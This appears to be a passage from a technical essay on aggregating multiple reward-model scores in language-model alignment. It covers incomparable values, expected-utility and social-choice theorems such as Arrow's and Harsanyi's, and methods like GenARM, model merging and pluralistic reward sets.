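A designer who ranks by the total can still store and publish the separate scores, which is enough for ranking and for comparing models. The separate scores help less when a policy is trained on a plain sum, because the policy receives only one number per response, and that number doesn't show which value lowered it. The policy can still learn which value was responsible over many responses, because different features of the text lower each score, but it probably needs more samples.

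### Values that may not be comparable

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. Other philosophers describe such options as incomparable. A common argument for both views considers a small improvement to one option. Suppose a bereaved person asks for advice, and a careful judge thinks that neither a warm answer nor a practical one is better. If the two were equal, correcting one clumsy phrase in the warm answer would make it better than the practical one. But the judge may well still think that neither is better, in which case the original answers were not equal.

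No real-valued score s can represent these judgements. If neither answer is better, the score has to make them equal:

s(warm) = s(practical)

The correction improves the warm answer, so s(warm, corrected) > s(warm). It follows that s(warm, corrected) > s(practical), but the judge denies that the corrected warm answer is better than the practical one.

A sceptic can reply that a true ranking exists and the judge is just unsure of it. A score would then be a best estimate, and nothing would be lost. This is hard to settle by experiment because a judge would hesitate the same way in both cases. The question also matters little in practice for most reward models, since their errors are much larger than the value of one corrected phrase.

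A designer who wants to allow for parity between responses can use a range of weights and call one response better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. The table uses helpfulness weights from 0.50 to 0.60.

| Response | Score at 0.50 | Score at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A with 0.1 more helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| B, balanced | 0.65 | 0.68 |

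The improved version of A is better than A throughout the range, but neither version is better or worse than B throughout. The judge's verdicts follow the same pattern. The designer could send pairs without a consistent winner to a person or leave them out of the training data.

### The case for a single number

A deployed model has to send one response, so it makes a choice even where its designer has declined to rank the options. If it chooses freely among unranked options, a series of choices can leave it with a worse response than it started with. For example, if response B is unranked against both response A and an improved version of A, the system could replace the improved version with B, and later replace B with the original A. Neither step replaces a response with one ranked below it, but the original A is worse than the improved version. A complete ordering prevents this.

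If a designer can compare any two texts and the comparisons never form a cycle, some score ranks all texts the same way. The designer could build this score by listing every possible text, which can be done because each is a finite string, and giving each in turn a number above those of the worse texts already scored and below those of the better ones. Equally good texts get the same number.

Training compares policies, which produce each response with some probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem covers this case under four axioms:

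- **Completeness:** for any two policies, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- **Continuity:** if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some random mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- **Independence:** mixing two policies with the same third policy, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

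If the axioms hold, there is a function u such that one policy is better than another exactly when its average u is higher. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary.

The theorem supports maximising the average of one number, but that number need not be a weighted sum. It could also be a product or a minimum. The completeness axiom requires that, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good, which Chang denies. The independence axiom fails for a designer who values variety, because it implies that alternating between two equally good poems is no better than always writing the same one. An objective with a KL penalty also departs from the theorem, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and isn't the average of any fixed score.

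A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to use a weighted sum. If a society's preferences obey the expected-utility axioms, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify adding up different people's utilities.

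The algebra is the same with values in place of people, but the indifference condition is harder to accept. It implies that a policy that alternates between the harmful answer and the refusal is exactly as good as one that always writes a response with the same average scores. A designer who prefers the consistent policy rejects the condition and so has a principled reason not to use a weighted sum.

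### Disagreement hidden in the weights

People can agree about every score and still disagree about the weights. Suppose a school wants a helpfulness weight of 0.3 and a research team wants 0.6. Among the four fluent responses, the school's weight ranks the refusal first and the team's ranks the harmful answer first. The average weight, 0.45, selects the balanced answer, which ranks second under both of the original weights.

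That is a reasonable compromise, but a published weight of 0.45 would look the same if everyone had wanted 0.45. The reason is a short piece of algebra. If person i has a share pᵢ of the say and gives score k the weight wᵢₖ, then

Σᵢ pᵢ · ( Σₖ wᵢₖ · zₖ ) = Σₖ ( Σᵢ pᵢ · wᵢₖ ) · zₖ

If each person scores a text with their own weighted sum of the reward models, averaging those scores is the same as using one weighted sum with the average of everyone's weights. A single set of weights therefore combines both the values and the people's differing priorities among them. A designer who picks the weights alone is in effect letting one person's priorities determine the score.

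Fixed weights can be defended on the grounds that any system serving many people has to settle such disputes somehow, and people can at least challenge weights that are published. The objection to fixed weights is therefore much stronger when a developer keeps them private or never explains them.

#### Disagreement inside each reward model

People also disagree about each value, and a reward model merges their judgements before the values are weighted. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this step. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with strong support and strong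 opposition.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the sample. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response P to response Q, so P ranks first. A developer then adds a copy of Q with a typing error, which everyone likes slightly less than Q. P beats both Q and the copy 60% of the time. Q beats P 40% of the time and the copy 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. Q now ranks first, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Language models often produce near-copies, so this could easily happen in real training data.

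Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. In one of the survey's examples, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first response higher. One comparison per annotator doesn't provide enough information to apply such a rule, since an even split of votes could come from general indifference or from two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

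The order of the two steps matters as well. The table shows three annotators' opinions of one response.

| Annotator | Helpful? | Harmless? | Good on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of three annotators may judge a response good on each of two values, while only one judges it good on both. If the annotators' judgments are combined separately for each value first, the response is approved even though two of the three annotators reject it. The log-sigmoid rule would multiply the two probabilities of 0.67 to get 0.44, although only a third of the annotators (0.33) think the response is good on both. Value-specific reward models trained on separate comparisons can't correct this, because the data don't record how the same person judged both values.

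### Arrow's theorem and reward scores

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, is often cited against combining preferences. It concerns rules that turn several voters' rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out his conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is an ordering, never a cycle.
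- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's strict preferences always decide the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. This theorem applies to values if each reward model counts as a voter. The table gives invented scores for three responses.

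| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Q | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| R | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A majority vote among the three reward models ranks text P above Q, Q above R, and R above P. Adding the models' scores removes this cycle and ranks P first.

The sum doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it uses the sizes of the gaps and the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that rankings carry too little information for satisfactory social choices. He argued that someone judging overall welfare, rather than counting votes, may be justified in using more information.

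The extra information helps only if the gaps are comparable between scorers. Tripling every harmlessness score in the table leaves that scorer's ranking unchanged but puts Q first, with 4.6 against 3.6 for P. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility returns if each voter's scale is arbitrary in this way. A weighted sum avoids the theorem only because the designer, when rescaling and weighting, has decided how much a point on each scale is worth. If that decision has no good basis, neither does the resulting order, even though the order satisfies every formal condition.

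Some rescaling methods also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the order of two responses can depend on which other responses are scored with them. Under rank scoring, removing the garbled text erased the refusal's lead over the balanced answer. Standardising each score within a group of responses, as GDPO does, has the same weakness. Standardising against a fixed reference sample avoids it.

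Arrow's theorem applies more directly to combining people's preferences, since annotators usually supply only comparisons. When the near-copy moved Q above P, the ranking violated independence in exactly Arrow's sense. Combined preferences can also form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent, and a reward model has to break the cycle somewhere because its scores always put responses in order. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences to find a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. If the preferences form a cycle, this policy mixes several responses.

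### "Reward is enough" and the reply

Researchers in reinforcement learning have debated a broader version of this question. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

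Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is just a special case of a list of rewards, one with only one entry. They add that weighted sums can't reach some good compromises, that no single number can represent some orderings, and that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when its goals change. Much of their paper concerns animals. For example, an animal can go hungry for hours but must respond to pain immediately, and they argue that no single signal could cover both.

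The evidence about animals has little bearing on scoring text. The claim that reward maximisation produces intelligence also has little bearing, because a designer could not use it to check whether a particular reward model measures good writing. The other arguments are more relevant, though not all of them count against using a single number.

The objection about compromises applies only to weighted sums. The lowest of the reward models' scores is also a single number, and using it can select a cautious answer that no set of weights would select.

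Their example of an ordering that no number can represent is a lexicographic one, in which any gain in harmlessness outweighs every gain in helpfulness. This is true if both scores can take any real value. Stored scores have limited precision, however. If both run from 0 to 100 in whole steps, then

101 · harmlessness + helpfulness

gives exactly the lexicographic order, because one step of harmlessness is worth more than the whole range of helpfulness. It would be a poor training reward, since differences in helpfulness would hardly affect the policy, and a policy with a higher average could still trade a rare loss of harmlessness for a general gain in helpfulness.

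The argument about changing goals applies most directly to generated text. When the weights change, a developer who has stored only the totals must score every text again, and a policy trained on the old total needs retraining.

Vamplew and colleagues also describe their agent as maximising a measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs. Both sides therefore accept some ranking of the options when choosing between them, and for scoring text the practical disagreement is about how early to fix that ranking.

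### Ways to leave the weights open

The simplest way to postpone the choice of weights is to store each response's separate scores and use the user's weights to select the best of n responses. This needs no new training, but it requires generating and scoring n responses for every prompt. The table compares three methods that avoid this extra computation.

| Method | What stays open | Training needed | Extra cost per answer |
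|---|---|---|---|
| Set weights during generation | The weights on values | One token-level reward model per value | One more model running for each value |
| Merge trained models | The weights on values | One policy per value | None after merging |
| Keep a set of reward functions | Whose view an answer follows | One reward model and one policy per function | None for one answer, several policies to show a range |

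#### Weights set during generation

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train reward models that score each token instead of only the finished response. Each is a language model πᵢ whose log-probabilities serve as rewards, and it learns from ordinary comparisons. The frozen base model π₀ then picks its next token with probability proportional to

π₀(token) · π₁(token)^(α₁/β) · … · π_K(token)^(α_K/β)

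The user can change the weights α without retraining. The method resembles *PoEM*, which multiplies specialist policies, except that here the other models are trained as rewards.

The researchers tested the method by using helpfulness and harmlessness reward models to steer Alpaca-7B, an older open model, and had GPT-4 judge the results on 500 prompts. The method gave better trade-offs than merging separately trained models, and about the same trade-offs as repeating reinforcement learning for each set of weights. Reward models with 7 billion parameters could also steer a 65-billion-parameter model that the researchers lacked the resources to train.

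Generating each token takes a pass through the base model and each reward model. Two 7-billion-parameter reward models would roughly triple the computation for a base model of the same size, but add only about a fifth for a 65-billion-parameter base model. Ordinary reward models that score whole responses won't work for this, so a developer has to train new ones.

User-set weights also need a sensible scale. In the experiment, the harmlessness coefficient ran from 5 to 0 as the helpfulness coefficient ran from 0 to 1, so setting a slider to the middle would not give the two equal importance. A user who sets harmlessness to zero may put other people at risk, so the developer would presumably keep a minimum harmlessness weight and would still decide part of the trade-off for everyone.

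#### Merging models trained for separate values

A developer can instead train one policy per value and combine their parameters:

merged = base + ω₁ · (model₁ − base) + … + ω_K · (model_K − base)

Merging produces a single model, so generating an answer takes no extra computation. But the merged changes can interfere with each other, and adding the helpfulness model may undo some of the gain in harmlessness.

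Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to reduce this interference. They train the models one after another and penalise each for parameter changes that are statistically dependent on the earlier models' changes. When merging the models, they let each weight ω vary separately between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary merging requires the weights to add up to 1. They then keep only the merged models that are Pareto-optimal on validation data.

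The table shows the average scores for LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's prompts, according to Ray2333's two GPT-2 reward models.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Ordinary merging | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| With free weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| With the penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| With both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty seems to matter most, but the size of the gain is puzzling. Removing the penalty lowered helpfulness by 1.0, while making it fifty times stronger barely changed the results. Either a slight penalty is enough or something else differed between the runs. The scorers are also small and only moderately accurate. GPT-4 provides some independent support for the new method, since it mostly preferred that method's answers to the alternatives' answers.

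The method needs one training run per value, but choosing among the merged models can require many tests. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 121 combinations to test for two values and 161,051 for five.

#### A set of reward functions for a divided population

The two methods above do not fix the weights on values, but each reward model or policy still learns from merged judgements. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps several reward functions, each with a share of the total weight. For any two responses, the combined weight of the functions that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between the two.

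If 70% of annotators prefer a response, a single reward function that outputs only a winner has a squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. Three equally weighted functions, two of which rank that response higher, have a squared error of about 0.001. Researchers have proved that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are.

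The functions are trained one at a time, each fitted to the error left by the others. On four datasets, with reward models built from Llama-3-8B, two to four functions together had a lower error than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. The functions also differed in how they ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

The single-function limit is a weak comparison in one respect, because it depends only on which response scores higher. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70% preference from the gap between two scores. But training on that model optimizes a policy for a single ranking, whereas each function in the set can be used to train a policy that reflects a different view. The system can then show several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

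The method requires several annotators for every pair of responses, but most preference datasets record only a majority label. One of the four datasets used scores from models instead of from people. The functions may not correspond to real groups, because many different populations could produce the same pairwise votes. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be safer than sampling from a range of opinions. Each function combines helpfulness, harmlessness and everything else into one number, so the method preserves disagreement between people but fixes the trade-off between values within each function.
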